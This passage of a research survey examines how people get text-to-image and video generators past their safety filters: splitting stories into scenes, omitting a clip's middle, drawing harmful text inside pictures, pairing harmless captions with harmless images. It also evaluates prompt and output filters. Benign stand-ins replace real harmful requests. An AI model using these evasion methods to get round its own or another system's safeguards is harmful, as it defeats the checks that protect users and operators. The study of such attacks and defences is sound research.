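Still, there is some direct evidence that scenes acquire a meaning in combination. Lee and colleagues took five prompts of three scenes each and generated three videos from every combination of scenes. Single scenes gave 1 or 2 unsafe videos out of 15, pairs 4 or 5, and all three scenes 11. If the scenes had acted independently, all three would have given about 4. The videos also became more alike as scenes were added, with the average cosine similarity between their captions rising from about 0.77 for single scenes to 0.92 for the full set. This is what one would expect if each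 added scene ruled out some ways to continue the story. The sample is tiny, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the five prompts. If they picked ones that had already worked, 11 is higher than typical prompts would give.

As with VEIL, the claim that every part is harmless is overstated. For violence, OpenAI's moderation tool gave average scores of 0.35 to the original requests, 0.22 to the complete split prompts and 0.04 to the individual scenes. For pornography, the averages were 0.79, 0.52 and 0.25. An average can also hide one bad scene, since four scenes average 0.25 if one scores 1 and the others 0. Some of the example scenes in the paper's appendix openly describe bare bodies or corpses. For most of the categories tested, a filter that checks the whole story has more evidence of harm than one that checks each scene separately.

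### A beginning, an end and a missing middle

A prompt can also leave out the event and describe only what comes before and after it, so that the model has to fill in the time between. On a service that forbids showing people eating cake, a user might ask for a clip that starts with a woman, a fork and a whole slice of cake, and ends with the same woman and a plate of crumbs.

A video diffusion model denoises all the frames together, so the middle ones have to fit both the slice and the crumbs. If M is a possible middle, the probability that the clip shows the forbidden event is

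P(event | start, end) = Σ P(M | start, end), summed over every M that contains the event.

The woman probably eats the cake, but the model could also cut to a later moment or show a dog stealing it. This sum grows as the two ends leave fewer possibilities for what happened between them.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested such prompts, with substitutes for explicit words, on the four services from the VEIL study. Success rates ranged from 45 per cent on Seedance to 60 per cent on Hailuo. When the prompts also described the middle, the average fell from about 52 to 31.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the model having less freedom to fill the gap. A simpler reason could be that describing the middle gives the filters more to catch.

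The paper's other results suggest that leaving out the middle doesn't explain the success by itself. The average success rate was 21 per cent when the prompts left out the middle but kept the explicit words, and 15 per cent when they replaced the words but kept the full sequence. Both are lower than the 32.5 per cent average for unaltered requests, though the samples differ. It is strange that two changes that each reduced success raised it so much together, and the paper doesn't explain why.

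*Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) reported higher success rates with a similar approach. It succeeded for 60.4 per cent of requests on Sora 2, 61.3 on Seedance, 64.6 on Kling and 69.6 on Veo 3.1, compared with 32.7 to 39.2 per cent for unaltered requests. When the researchers removed only the division into a beginning and an end, success on Veo 3.1 fell to 45.2 per cent. This is better evidence that leaving out the middle matters, although it comes from one service.

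Peng and colleagues also repeated the scene-splitting attack and got a 52.3 per cent success rate on Sora 2, compared with 68.6 per cent in the original paper. More than half of that difference comes from three additional categories, two of which are public figures and copyright. Every method had low success rates in those two, probably because the model has to render a recognisable face or logo.

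In these experiments, the descriptions of the clip's start and end had to pass a guard model separately, so "harmless" is defined more precisely here than in the other studies. But the researchers also had a language model infer from both descriptions what happened in between, and used this to estimate how harmful the clip would be. A prompt filter could make the same inference and judge the undescribed middle as well as the two ends.

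### The same methods on one open model

Each of these methods ranks first in its own paper. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them under the same conditions in September 2026, using the open model CogVideoX-5B with GPT-4o mini as a prompt filter and allowing ten tries for each of 70 requests.

| Kind of prompt | Requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Sound and style (VEIL) | 25.7 |
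| Story split into scenes | 35.7 |
| Beginning and end (Chen and colleagues) | 27.1 |
| Beginning and end (Peng and colleagues) | 47.1 |
| Two older rewording methods | 72.9 and 77.1 |

The two older methods scored well above the newer ones, although the one that scored 72.9 per cent had done much worse than the newer methods in three of the earlier papers. For most of the newer methods, the main obstacle was getting the generator to produce an unsafe video, rather than getting the prompt past the filter. Of all the VEIL prompts submitted, 88.5 per cent passed the filter but produced a safe video, and the figure for split stories was 83.7 per cent. A prompt indirect enough to pass the filter can easily be too indirect for the generator to produce the unsafe content.

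The test was unfavourable to storytelling. The clips had 17 frames and lasted about two seconds, which leaves little time for a sequence of events. The test also used a fixed list of prompts for each method, although VEIL and scene splitting were designed to adjust their prompts based on the results. The filter was instructed to look only for explicit descriptions, which makes it easier for any reworded prompt to pass. The comparison is not fully independent, because one of the researchers helped to develop the older method that scored 77.1 per cent. Even so, the results are a good reason not to expect the high figures for commercial systems to hold for every generator.

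### What sampled frames can miss

Output filters typically check sampled frames one by one, according to Peng and colleagues, so they can miss brief events, as a judge model can. If a bite of cake lasts one second, a filter that samples one frame per second will always include it, but one that samples a frame every three seconds to save money will miss it two times out of three. Even when a sampled frame shows the bite, the classifier still has to recognise it.

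Checking more frames won't help a filter if no single frame shows the forbidden event. Every frame of the bakery video shows an ordinary shop, and the queue-jumping is visible only in the order in which people reach the counter. A filter could therefore examine all 120 frames of a five-second clip and pass each one.

The attack studies reveal little about the first weakness, though they are often taken as evidence for both. Their judges also saw only sampled frames, taken every second or half second in the three papers that state an interval. Every attack correctly judged successful therefore produced unsafe content that was visible in those frames, and a service that examined the same frames with an equally good judge would have caught it. An attack counted as a failure if its unsafe content appeared only between the sampled frames. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss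 brief unsafe content.

The studies are more informative about the order of events, because the judge received the frames of a clip together. VEIL succeeded on 62 to 72 per cent of the requests for harmful sequences of actions. But the judge also had the original forbidden request, so it had a description of what to look for. A commercial filter receives either the reworded prompt or no prompt at all.

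A result from Fang and colleagues hints that brief events matter. When they also required the forbidden event to persist in the clip, the success rate for split stories fell from 35.7 to 24.3 per cent, so about a third of the requests that had succeeded never produced an event that lasted. None of the studies varied the number of frames that a filter examined. A direct test would run the same clips through one classifier at several sampling rates, judging the frames separately and then together, and compare the verdicts with those of people who had watched the clips in full.

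## Text drawn inside the picture

Typographic embedding means having the generator draw readable text on an object or document within the picture, such as a shop sign, a label or a newspaper. A classifier trained on scenes can check the whole picture without processing the text in it. This weakness hardly mattered before generators could produce legible, correctly spelled text.

### From garbled letters to full pages

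Early generators misspelled words mainly because their text encoders looked up a number for each word or word fragment, and the number for "umbrella" carries no information about its letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) found that these "character-blind" encoders learn to spell almost perfectly if they are large enough, but that those in image generators of the time were too small. Generators could also learn spelling from writing in their training pictures, but this worked less well than using an encoder that receives individual characters.

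Developers have since tried several remedies. *UltraText Bench* (2026) describes encoders that process text byte by byte, systems that give the generator an image of the lettering to follow, and language models that plan where each piece of text will go. It also measures progress with 432 prompts, half English and half Chinese, for text-heavy pictures such as posters, receipts and newspapers. The prompts supply all the wording, and a vision-language model rates each picture from 0 to 100, mainly on whether the text is correct, complete and legible.

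| Model | Overall | English, about 490 characters | English, about 2,390 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.9 | 75.8 | 37.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 58.0 | 97.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

These ratings are not percentages of correct letters, and one picture with degraded small characters received full marks, but rating errors like that can't explain such a large improvement. In March 2025, OpenAI already described GPT-4o's image generator as "reliably incorporating text into images". GPT Image 1, the developer version, could draw the text on a shop front but not a full page of text. About a year later, GPT Image 2 could do both.

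### Filters that don't read

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that generators tend to copy text from the prompt into the picture, even when developers have filtered the training pictures to keep scenes safe.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* measured how well filters detect offensive lettering. The researchers put offensive words into harmless requests for things like printed T-shirts and ran them on five generators. They then tested the pictures with a classifier for unsafe scenes, with Stable Diffusion's original checker, and with a filter that used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the lettering into text for a text classifier. The table gives the percentage of pictures each filter caught.

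| Generator | Scene classifier | Original checker | OCR and text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.6 | 27.5 | 49.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Infinity | 9.7 | 31.2 | 64.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 76.4 |
| FLUX | 16.2 | 46.5 | 90.8 |

The original checker did surprisingly well, even though nobody designed it to read text. The researchers attribute this to its CLIP encoder, which recognises some written words.

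The researchers started with 2,954 words from public lists of slurs and kept only the 437 that the text classifier confidently recognised as offensive, so the reading filter's misses come from how the words were drawn. Some of the missed words had small spelling errors that a person would read past, but others may have been illegible and therefore harmless. The filter worked best on images from FLUX, the model that spelled most accurately.

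Because of how the words were selected, the text classifier would have caught all of them in the prompt, before the generator drew anything. Lettering creates a gap in filtering mainly when the prompt doesn't reveal the problem, which can happen because the words are harmless until they appear beside a particular picture, or because the generator composes the harmful text itself.

### A harmless picture with a harmless caption

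Suppose a service forbids insulting anybody's cooking, and a user requests a picture of a pie with a sign next to it. A burnt pie with a sign that reads "Grandma made this" is an insult, and so is a perfect pie with a sign that reads "Grandma didn't make this". If the signs are swapped, both pictures are fine.

A filter might give the pie a score a and the sign a score b, and refuse the picture if the sum exceeds a threshold t. To judge all four pictures correctly, it would need

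a(burnt) + b(made) > t and a(perfect) + b(didn't) > t,

a(burnt) + b(didn't) ≤ t and a(perfect) + b(made) ≤ t.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four scores total more than 2t, but adding the two in the second line shows that they total at most 2t. Both can't be true, so no filter of this kind can work, however well it scores pies and signs, and a working filter has to evaluate the two together.

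Text and an image can also combine to make a false claim. A station entrance and a notice reading "Closed until Friday" are each harmless on their own, but a realistic picture of the notice on the entrance could mislead travellers if the station is open.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested nine generators on requests for scenes and written messages that are unsafe only in combination. They used GPT-4 to write 1,400 requests covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. They discarded any request whose scene or message was unsafe by itself. The study appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

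GPT-4o classified between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent of the pictures as unsafe, depending on the generator. The rate for DALL·E 3 was 68.2 per cent, but this counts only the 76.9 per cent of requests that passed OpenAI's own filters. Its rate over all requests was therefore about 52 per cent.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to spelling. OCR found at least part of the requested message in 50 per cent of DALL·E 3's pictures but in only 3 per cent of those from Safe Latent Diffusion, which they name as the safest model. If they are right, bad spelling was another accidental safeguard that has since largely disappeared. However, the paper's breakdown of hate speech lists the lowest figures under a different model, Proteus, which spelled fairly well. One of the labels must be wrong, and if the low figures belong to Proteus, the link with spelling is weaker.

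The judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable. It matched the researchers' hand labels on 74.3 per cent of 482 pictures and wrongly flagged 24.3 per cent of the safe ones. If it had made that error equally often for every generator, they would all have scored about 24 per cent or more, but one scored 7.4. Its errors must have varied between generators, so the rates cannot be corrected simply. The study is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

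The researchers also sent 44 hate-speech requests to each of three online services, asking for two pictures per request. Midjourney rejected none of them, and about a quarter of its pictures were unsafe. Gen-2 rejected 4.5 per cent of the requests and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4 per cent, but the published rates imply that each still produced 31 unsafe pictures out of a possible 88.

### Testing filters on the combinations

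To test prompt filters, Liu and colleagues added 5,600 harmless prompts, which they made by removing or replacing either the scene or the message in the unsafe ones. A filter that accepted everything would then be right 80 per cent of the time. If a filter catches a share r of the unsafe prompts and has a false positive rate e, its accuracy is

0.8(1 − e) + 0.2r,

which is above 80 per cent only if r is more than four times e.

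Almost nothing met that standard. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 80.3 per cent for hate speech and 80.2 for physical harm. Keyword lists scored just under 80, and GPT-3.5 scored between 72.8 and 77.3. More elaborate instructions didn't help enough, and the best result for o1, an early reasoning model, was 71 per cent. A classifier the researchers trained for the task scored exactly 80.0, the same score it would get by accepting every prompt.

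The test was deliberately hard, because each harmless prompt shared half its content with an unsafe one. The filters could not tell such pairs apart, but ordinary requests would cause fewer false alarms. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at working out what a sentence implies.

Image classifiers run on the finished pictures did little better. The strongest, Q16, beat the better of two trivial strategies (accepting everything or refusing everything) by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

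### When the writing itself is the harm

Some text is forbidden no matter what the rest of the picture shows. Suppose a service bans pancake recipes. A scene classifier classifies a kitchen with a recipe card on the wall like any other kitchen, but anyone who reads the card can make pancakes. The prompt doesn't need to include the recipe, because current generators can write one.

In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues tested seven generators on 150 harmful requests from two collections originally meant for chat models. Their attack succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34.9 per cent for the best earlier methods. Unaltered requests succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time, so the earlier methods added little. Researchers had designed those methods for scenes or for chat models, not for lettering.

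Some of the gain came from revising each prompt up to twice after seeing the result. Without revisions, success on Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 68 to 52 per cent, still well above the 38 per cent of the best earlier method. GPT-4o judged the pictures and agreed with three volunteers 92.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was much higher than in the earlier study, probably because a page of instructions is easier to judge than an implied meaning.

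OpenAI's models were the most resistant. Attack success rates were between 42 and 58 per cent on GPT Image 1 and 1.5, compared with 82 and 91 per cent on HunyuanImage 3.0, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent. Ying and colleagues suggest that Hunyuan is vulnerable because its developers optimised it to draw text well. But on the easiest English prompts in *UltraText Bench*, Hunyuan scored 48, while GPT Image 1 scored 76 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 97. Since OpenAI's models drew text better and were still harder to misuse, OpenAI's safeguards are a likelier explanation for the gap than differences in text-drawing ability.

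### Judging the prompt's intent

Ying and colleagues added eight existing defences to the generators, but most made little difference. Llama Guard 2, which reads the prompt, lowered the attack's success rate on the open model Qwen-Image only from 71 to 69 per cent. LlavaGuard, which inspects the picture, lowered it on Nano Banana Pro from 68 to 65 per cent. The researchers think Llama Guard 2 failed because the prompts resembled harmless requests for a document, and LlavaGuard failed because its developers trained it to recognise offensive scenes.

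They then instructed a newer language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to infer each prompt's real purpose. It caught 64 of 100 attack prompts and refused 4 of 200 harmless texts (100 captions of ordinary photographs and 100 exam questions).

The judge was by far the best of the defences Ying and colleagues tested on prompts, although they present its 36 misses as proof of how stealthy the attack is. If the missed prompts were no more likely to work than the others, the judge would cut the attack's success rate on Qwen-Image from 71 to about 26 per cent. That estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who knew about the judge could adapt to it.

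If one request in a thousand were harmful, a filter with these rates would block about 31 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. The real ratio could be worse, because neither harmless set consisted of requests for posters or documents, the requests that most resemble the attack.

### The same request as text and as a picture

A chat model that refuses to write something may still draw it. In *TY=>0* (July 2026), Xie, Zeng and colleagues sent each of 400 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image twice, asking once for a text answer and once for a picture. The model complied with 175 more requests when asked for a picture, a difference of 43.8 percentage points. Compliance was higher for pictures in all eight categories of harm.

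The researchers conclude that safety training for text answers doesn't reliably carry over to text in pictures. This is plausible, but the result comes from one model with one attempt per request. It also measures compliance rather than harm, so a picture that only repeated the words of the request would count even though it gave readers no new information.

In the paper's other experiments, a judge model counted a picture as a success only if it contained seriously harmful text. Unaltered requests from the same collection succeeded 12 per cent of the time on Nano Banana Pro and never on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, although optimised prompts did far better on both. The gap in usable harmful content may therefore be much smaller than 43.8 points, and it probably differs between companies.

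### Reading the finished picture

OCR avoids the problem of disguised prompts because it reads what the generator drew. Xie and colleagues compared it with other filters on attack prompts and pictures from GPT-Image-2. A keyword list let through 95 per cent of the prompts, and a perplexity filter, which looks for gibberish, let through 96 per cent. An image filter based on CLIP let through 95 per cent of the pictures and blocked 1 per cent of harmless ones. Q16 let through 78 per cent and blocked 7 per cent of harmless ones.

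The reading filter used EasyOCR, a free program from 2020, to transcribe the text and the guard model Llama Guard to check it. When the text was plainly set, only 9 per cent of the pictures got through, so the harmful content was evidently easy to recognise once transcribed. When the lettering was unusual but people could still read it, up to 81 per cent got through. Xie and colleagues discuss false alarms for the two image filters but not for this one.

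The 81 per cent reflects the limits of EasyOCR in particular. OCR programs are designed to read lines of text that look roughly like those in their training data, and if the transcription is nonsense, the guard model has no meaningful text to judge. GPT-5, the judge model in the main experiments, counted a success only when it found detailed harmful text in the picture, so it could evidently read much of what EasyOCR could not. However, like the judges in the video studies, it had the original request to guide it.

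### What a better reader would need

A better reader needs to cover every script the generator can write. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported the improvement when the model was released in April 2026. The benchmark scores confirm it for Chinese, with GPT Image 1.5 scoring 18 on the longest texts and GPT Image 2 scoring 99. Ying and colleagues tested only English, so their results don't show how well the defences work in other languages.

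A safety filter also has to cope with misspellings. *UltraText Bench* mentions that vision-language models sometimes silently correct a misspelled word as they read it. This is a flaw when the model is grading spelling, but it is useful in a safety filter because people do the same. In the tests of offensive lettering, the text classifier could give a very low score to a slightly misspelled slur that a person would still easily recognize.

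The reader then has to interpret the words in their setting. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* gives the example of "yellow fever", which refers to a disease when it appears on a hospital wall but can be a sexual remark about ethnicity beside a picture of certain people. *DefenSee* (2025), a defence for pictures that users send to chat models, identifies the main subject and extracts any readable text, then passes both to a later step that assesses the threat. A service could apply the same steps to pictures it has generated.

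When a model reads the words in a picture, they can distort how it interprets the rest of the image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives the example of a cat labelled "Goose" that a model classifies as a goose. In tests reported in *QuISE* (2026), misleading words lowered the accuracy of vision-language models from 89 to 57 per cent. Removing the words or replacing them with neutral ones raised accuracy back to 87 per cent.

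An output filter can't just erase the text in an image, because the text may be what breaks the rule. It could check the image with the text removed, then the transcribed text alone, then both together. The combined check is necessary for cases like the pie and its sign, but it is also the only one that a misleading label could still affect.

### Applying text rules to pictures

A filter that can read the text in a picture may still let harmful text through if no rule covers it. OpenAI found such a gap while preparing ChatGPT Images 2.0. It prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a few accurate enough to do so. OpenAI then adapted its existing policy on biological risks to images and had its reasoning model monitor all of the generator's inputs and outputs under that policy. It tested the monitor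 on 772 pictures and describes the results as comparable to those of its text systems, but gives no figures for them.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the generator answer biology and cybersecurity questions by writing in the picture, and graded the answers by the same criteria as a chat model's. Neither of the two new models reached the level OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards anyway. Applying the same standards to text in pictures as to chat answers addresses the discrepancy that Xie and colleagues measured, at least for these two subjects.

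Results were weaker for other kinds of wrongdoing. In OpenAI's adversarial tests of the larger model, 2.86 per cent of requests in that category ended with an unsafe picture reaching the user, the highest rate of any category. Among requests that didn't yield a safe picture, the share was about 22 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for sexual content. These percentages fit only 7 unsafe pictures out of 245 requests, and the card doesn't give the number that contained writing. But instructions for committing a crime are more naturally written than drawn, so a weakness in reading text would be likely to appear in this category.

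### The cost to posters, news and satire

Safety filters seem to block few requests for pictures of ordinary documents. *UltraText Bench* requested 1,728 text-heavy pictures from GPT Image 2, and the service refused 5 (0.3 per cent) on safety grounds, 4 of them from a single prompt. However, the prompts were for items such as menus, invoices and certificates, with placeholders for contact details, so they contained little that a filter might block.

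News pictures and public notices are harder to filter because they often quote harmful text to report it or warn about it. A poster that warns pensioners about a fraud may reproduce the fraudulent letter, and a front page about racist graffiti may show the graffiti. A filter that transcribes the words and classifies them without the picture will treat the warning like the fraud. If a service banned umbrellas, such a filter would refuse a sign that reads "No umbrellas". A filter that analyzes the whole picture can allow for quotation, but dishonest users can exploit any exception by presenting banned text as a warning or news.

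Satire depends on the same mechanism that Liu and colleagues studied. A cartoon might show the burnt pie with the caption "The minister's plan for growth", and neither half would be funny alone. A filter that gets better at detecting insulting combinations will also detect cartoons like this one more reliably.

Whether a filter should block such images is a matter of policy, and the policies in these tests are strict. Liu and colleagues counted political satire as a form of hate speech. It had the lowest average unsafe rate of the eight forms, 14.9 per cent, which they attribute mainly to the generators' failure to convey the point. Better generators will fail at this less often. OpenAI lists religious satire among the things its filters should guard against. It belongs to a mixed category in which the larger Images 2.5 model's filters blocked 23.9 per cent of adversarial requests. The card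 doesn't show how much of that was satire, or how often the filters block a cartoon that the rules allow.

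## Checking and rewriting the prompt

A service that recognises a forbidden request from its wording can refuse it without generating the picture. Some methods only match letters, while others work out what the picture would show. Methods that take more account of meaning generally catch more kinds of rewording. However, a filter can score well against altered prompts by refusing a large share of all prompts, so the score means little without a false positive rate.

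### Word lists and trained classifiers

Suppose a service forbids pictures of people wearing hats. A keyword filter that includes "hat" blocks "a man in a top hat" but misses "a man in a fedora". If the filter searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, it also blocks "a dog that chases its tail", because "that" contains "hat".

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a list of banned words on thousands of prompts. Half were harmful, so a filter that accepted everything would score 50 per cent. The list classified 80.5 per cent of prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained the listed words, but only 54.9 per cent when a language model had replaced those words with synonyms. A second list scored 48.2 per cent on the synonyms, which means it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, possibly because the filter searched for strings of letters.

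A trained classifier should recognise "fedora" if its training examples included similar prompts, but it may miss a description or metaphor unlike any of them.

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025 and later revised) compares several types of filter using 200 requests, mostly for sexual pictures. The table shows the percentage of requests that passed each filter after an older method replaced individual words, and after a language model reworded the whole prompt.

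| Filter | Words replaced | Whole prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Classifier for sexual text | 14.5 | 31.0 |
| Classifier for toxic text | 62.1 | 97.5 |
| ShieldLM (guard model) | 8.9 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (language model) | 35.5 | 97.0 |

The classifier for sexual text refused 69 per cent of the fully reworded prompts, which makes it seem by far the most robust against full rewording. However, it also flagged 68.9 per cent of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, so it distinguished the two groups no better than refusing 69 per cent of requests at random would have.

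The other figures in the last column are also hard to interpret. In one test, Chen and colleagues optimised the prompts against ShieldLM and sent them unchanged to the other filters. In another, they optimised the prompts against each filter separately. They report identical rates for all six filters in both tests, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains by optimising prompts against a particular filter.

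The comparison is still good evidence that a filter that blocks one kind of rewording may not block another. ShieldLM blocked over 90 per cent of the prompts with replaced words but almost none of the fully reworded ones. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents another prompt defence, also warns against testing a filter on a single family of attacks.

### Comparing a prompt with forbidden concepts

Latent Guard (2024) tried to combine the flexibility of a keyword list with some understanding of meaning. Simply comparing the embedding of a whole prompt with that of a listed word, such as "hat", works poorly because most of the words in a prompt like "a man in a fedora waits for a bus beside a frozen fountain" have nothing to do with hats. A filter that compared ordinary CLIP embeddings was only 55.7 per cent accurate on synonyms.

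Latent Guard adds a small trained network to the generator's text encoder. For each forbidden concept c, the network compares c with every word in the prompt p and gives the related words more weight. It then combines them into a vector h(p, c), in which "fedora" counts for much more than "fountain" if c is "hat". With h(c) as the stored vector for the concept, the filter refuses the prompt if

1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ

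for any concept on the list, where γ is the threshold. An operator can ban something new by storing one more vector, without retraining the network.

To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts for 578 harmful concepts, then a harmless version of each prompt. Training moved the vector for each harmful prompt towards its concept and away from the harmless versions. Leaving out the harmless versions lowered the AUC on synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt is scored as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

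The complete Latent Guard system classified 82.8 per cent of prompts correctly in the synonym test and 82.9 per cent when the harmful prompts contained optimised gibberish. A language model with seven billion parameters, weak by current standards, scored 76.4 and 86.7 per cent on the same two tests. It took 383 milliseconds per prompt, while Latent Guard took about one millisecond.

The test may also have been too easy. The instruction for the harmless versions specified "a very positive statement", and in the paper's example a murder becomes a kiss. A filter could do fairly well on this test by separating cheerful sentences from grim ones, but it would then wrongly refuse a harmless prompt about a funeral.

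The method depends heavily on its list of concepts. On a separate collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4 to 60.0 per cent when the researchers removed half of them. The method should also struggle when words imply something only in combination. For example, "Gentlemen in the royal enclosure at Ascot, 1910" strongly implies top hats, though none of its words means a hat.

*InGuard*, the Alibaba system from September 2026, also reuses the generator's text encoder. Newer generators use large language models as encoders, which capture more of a sentence's meaning than CLIP does. A small network grades each prompt as benign, risky or unsafe. *InGuard* reports false alarms on 3.8 to 6.6 per cent of harmless prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0 and 13.1 per cent for two separate classifiers. Unlike Latent Guard, the system has fixed categories, so banning something new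 requires retraining. The test prompts were not written to evade filters, and the developers list robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work.

### Translating the embedding back into words

A prompt can look like nonsense to a person and still have an embedding that leads the generator to draw a hat. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *GuardT2I*, a 2024 paper, proposed translating the embedding into a readable sentence. Their system works in four steps:

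1. The generator's text encoder embeds the prompt as usual.
2. A language model, trained on 10 million web captions and their embeddings, writes a sentence based on the embedding.
3. A program searches the sentence for forbidden words.
4. Another model compares the sentence with the original prompt, and the service refuses the request if they differ too much.

If gibberish has nearly the same embedding as "a man in a hat", the translation should be something like "a man wearing a hat", and the word list catches "hat". If the list omits "hat", the comparison in step 4 still catches the prompt, because the translation looks nothing like the gibberish. An ordinary prompt comes back almost unchanged. The check takes about 0.06 seconds and runs while the generator works, so the user doesn't wait for it.

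Nearly all of GuardT2I's performance comes from the comparison. On four sets of altered prompts, the word list alone had an average AUC of 0.60, the comparison alone 0.95, and the two together 0.96. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects prompts whose wording doesn't match their meaning. It would turn a fluent description such as "a dome of grey felt with a narrow brim, resting on a man's head" back into much the same sentence, so it would find no mismatch and perhaps no forbidden word.

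The results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 5 per cent of harmless prompts. Attacks then succeeded with 26.4 per cent of human-written sexual prompts, but with only 3.2 to 10.2 per cent of the prompts in four machine-optimised sets. Catching 95 per cent of altered prompts would have required refusing an average of 19 per cent of harmless ones.

The system was fairly robust against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. They succeeded at most 16 per cent of the time, or 24 per cent with twice the computation. A prompt has to resemble its translation to pass the comparison, which makes its meaning harder to hide.

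GuardT2I also had trouble with unfamiliar words. It flagged a harmless prompt that mentioned Malayalam, a language of southern India, because the translation garbled a rare word. Yang and colleagues considered such errors less harmful because the generator could hardly draw rare terms anyway. That was reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but current generators draw rare terms much better, so the same mistake would now block pictures that users could otherwise have had.

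### Asking a language model about intent

A modern language model can put a prompt into plain words without access to the embedding. As a guard model, it can describe the picture the prompt is likely to produce, including anything the words only imply, and then compare that description with the operator's policy. For the prompt about Ascot, the description should mention top hats. This can catch synonyms, indirect descriptions and combinations of harmless phrases. It will still miss some prompts that have a plausible innocent reading, and it can't predict results that depend on the random noise.

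The evidence so far is mixed. An intent check caught 64 of 100 attack prompts that hid harmful text, and GPT-4 sharply reduced the success of sound cues for sexual content. But GPT-4.1 let through 97 per cent of the fully reworded prompts in the comparison of filters.

Some of those passes may have been correct, because a filter should accept a prompt that has lost its forbidden meaning. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each picture matched the original request, which doesn't establish whether the picture broke a rule. People who compared 200 generated pictures with the original requests found that 49 didn't match at all.

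Evading a guard model also tends to take repeated attempts. In the same study, 63 per cent of requests got past ShieldLM within 5 attempts, 78 per cent within 10 and 99 per cent within 50. A service that counts how many of an account's recent prompts were refused could therefore stop some attacks that succeed when the filter checks each prompt separately.

Training a model to refuse a subject may not stop prompts that use a rare expression for it. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this on models that generate both text and images. After being trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet, the models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet", but only one ever refused prompts that used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet. A developer who doesn't know the expression can't test for it. Asking a guard model to explain what a prompt means might reveal such gaps if the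 guard model knows the expression.

### Rewriting instead of refusing

A service can also change the prompt. A language model identifies the forbidden part, removes or replaces it, and passes the new version to the generator. If fedoras were forbidden, "a man in a fedora waits for a bus" might become "a bare-headed man waits for a bus".

A prompt filter can only accept or refuse an ambiguous request, but a rewriter can make a forbidden picture less likely. For example, if hats are forbidden and adding "bare-headed" to the prompt lowers the chance of a hat from 30 to 2 per cent, nearly every user gets a permitted picture. Rewriting is therefore most useful when the prompt is ambiguous or the user would get a forbidden picture by accident.

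Rewriting works less well against deliberate evasion, because the rewriter has to detect the problem first. If it interprets the dome of grey felt as furniture, it will leave the description in place. A rewriter that also adds detail to short prompts could make the hat easier to draw.

POSI, an early example, is a small language model trained to turn harmful prompts into safe ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) classes it as a defence against openly harmful prompts only, whereas GuardT2I also covers adversarial ones. *DiSCO* (2026) optimises prompts as a defence. It cites two other methods from 2026. In one, a language-model agent rewrites the prompt. The other, PromptGuard, steers the generator with a "soft prompt" made of learned numbers instead of words. InGuard adjusts the embeddings of prompts it grades as risky, and T2VShield,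 a defence for video, combines rewriting with checks on the output.

*OVERT* tested rewriting for the opposite purpose, to get harmless prompts past overcautious filters, and found that it often changed their meaning. For prompts about illegal activities, rewriting cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74 to 3 per cent, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66 per cent for sexual content. Adding context, such as an educational purpose, generally preserved the meaning, while replacing sensitive terms often distorted it.

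Attackers also reword prompts until a filter accepts them, so a service that automatically reworded rejected prompts for its users would need another way to establish that a request was harmless.

Silent rewriting can also leave users unaware that the service changed their prompt. A user who receives a bare-headed man may blame the generator, whereas a refusal would at least make it clear that something went wrong. A teacher who asks for a street scene from 1910 could get a misleading picture and not know why. Showing the revised prompt would reveal the change, but it would also let an attacker see what the service had noticed.

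### When the prompt comes with a picture

When a video service accepts a starting picture along with the prompt, whether the prompt is harmless can depend on the picture. Suppose the service allows hats on hooks but not on heads, and a user writes "he takes it off the hook and puts it on". The clip is allowed if the picture shows a coat on the hook, but forbidden if it shows a hat. The picture of the hat is itself harmless if the prompt only asks for the man to open a window.

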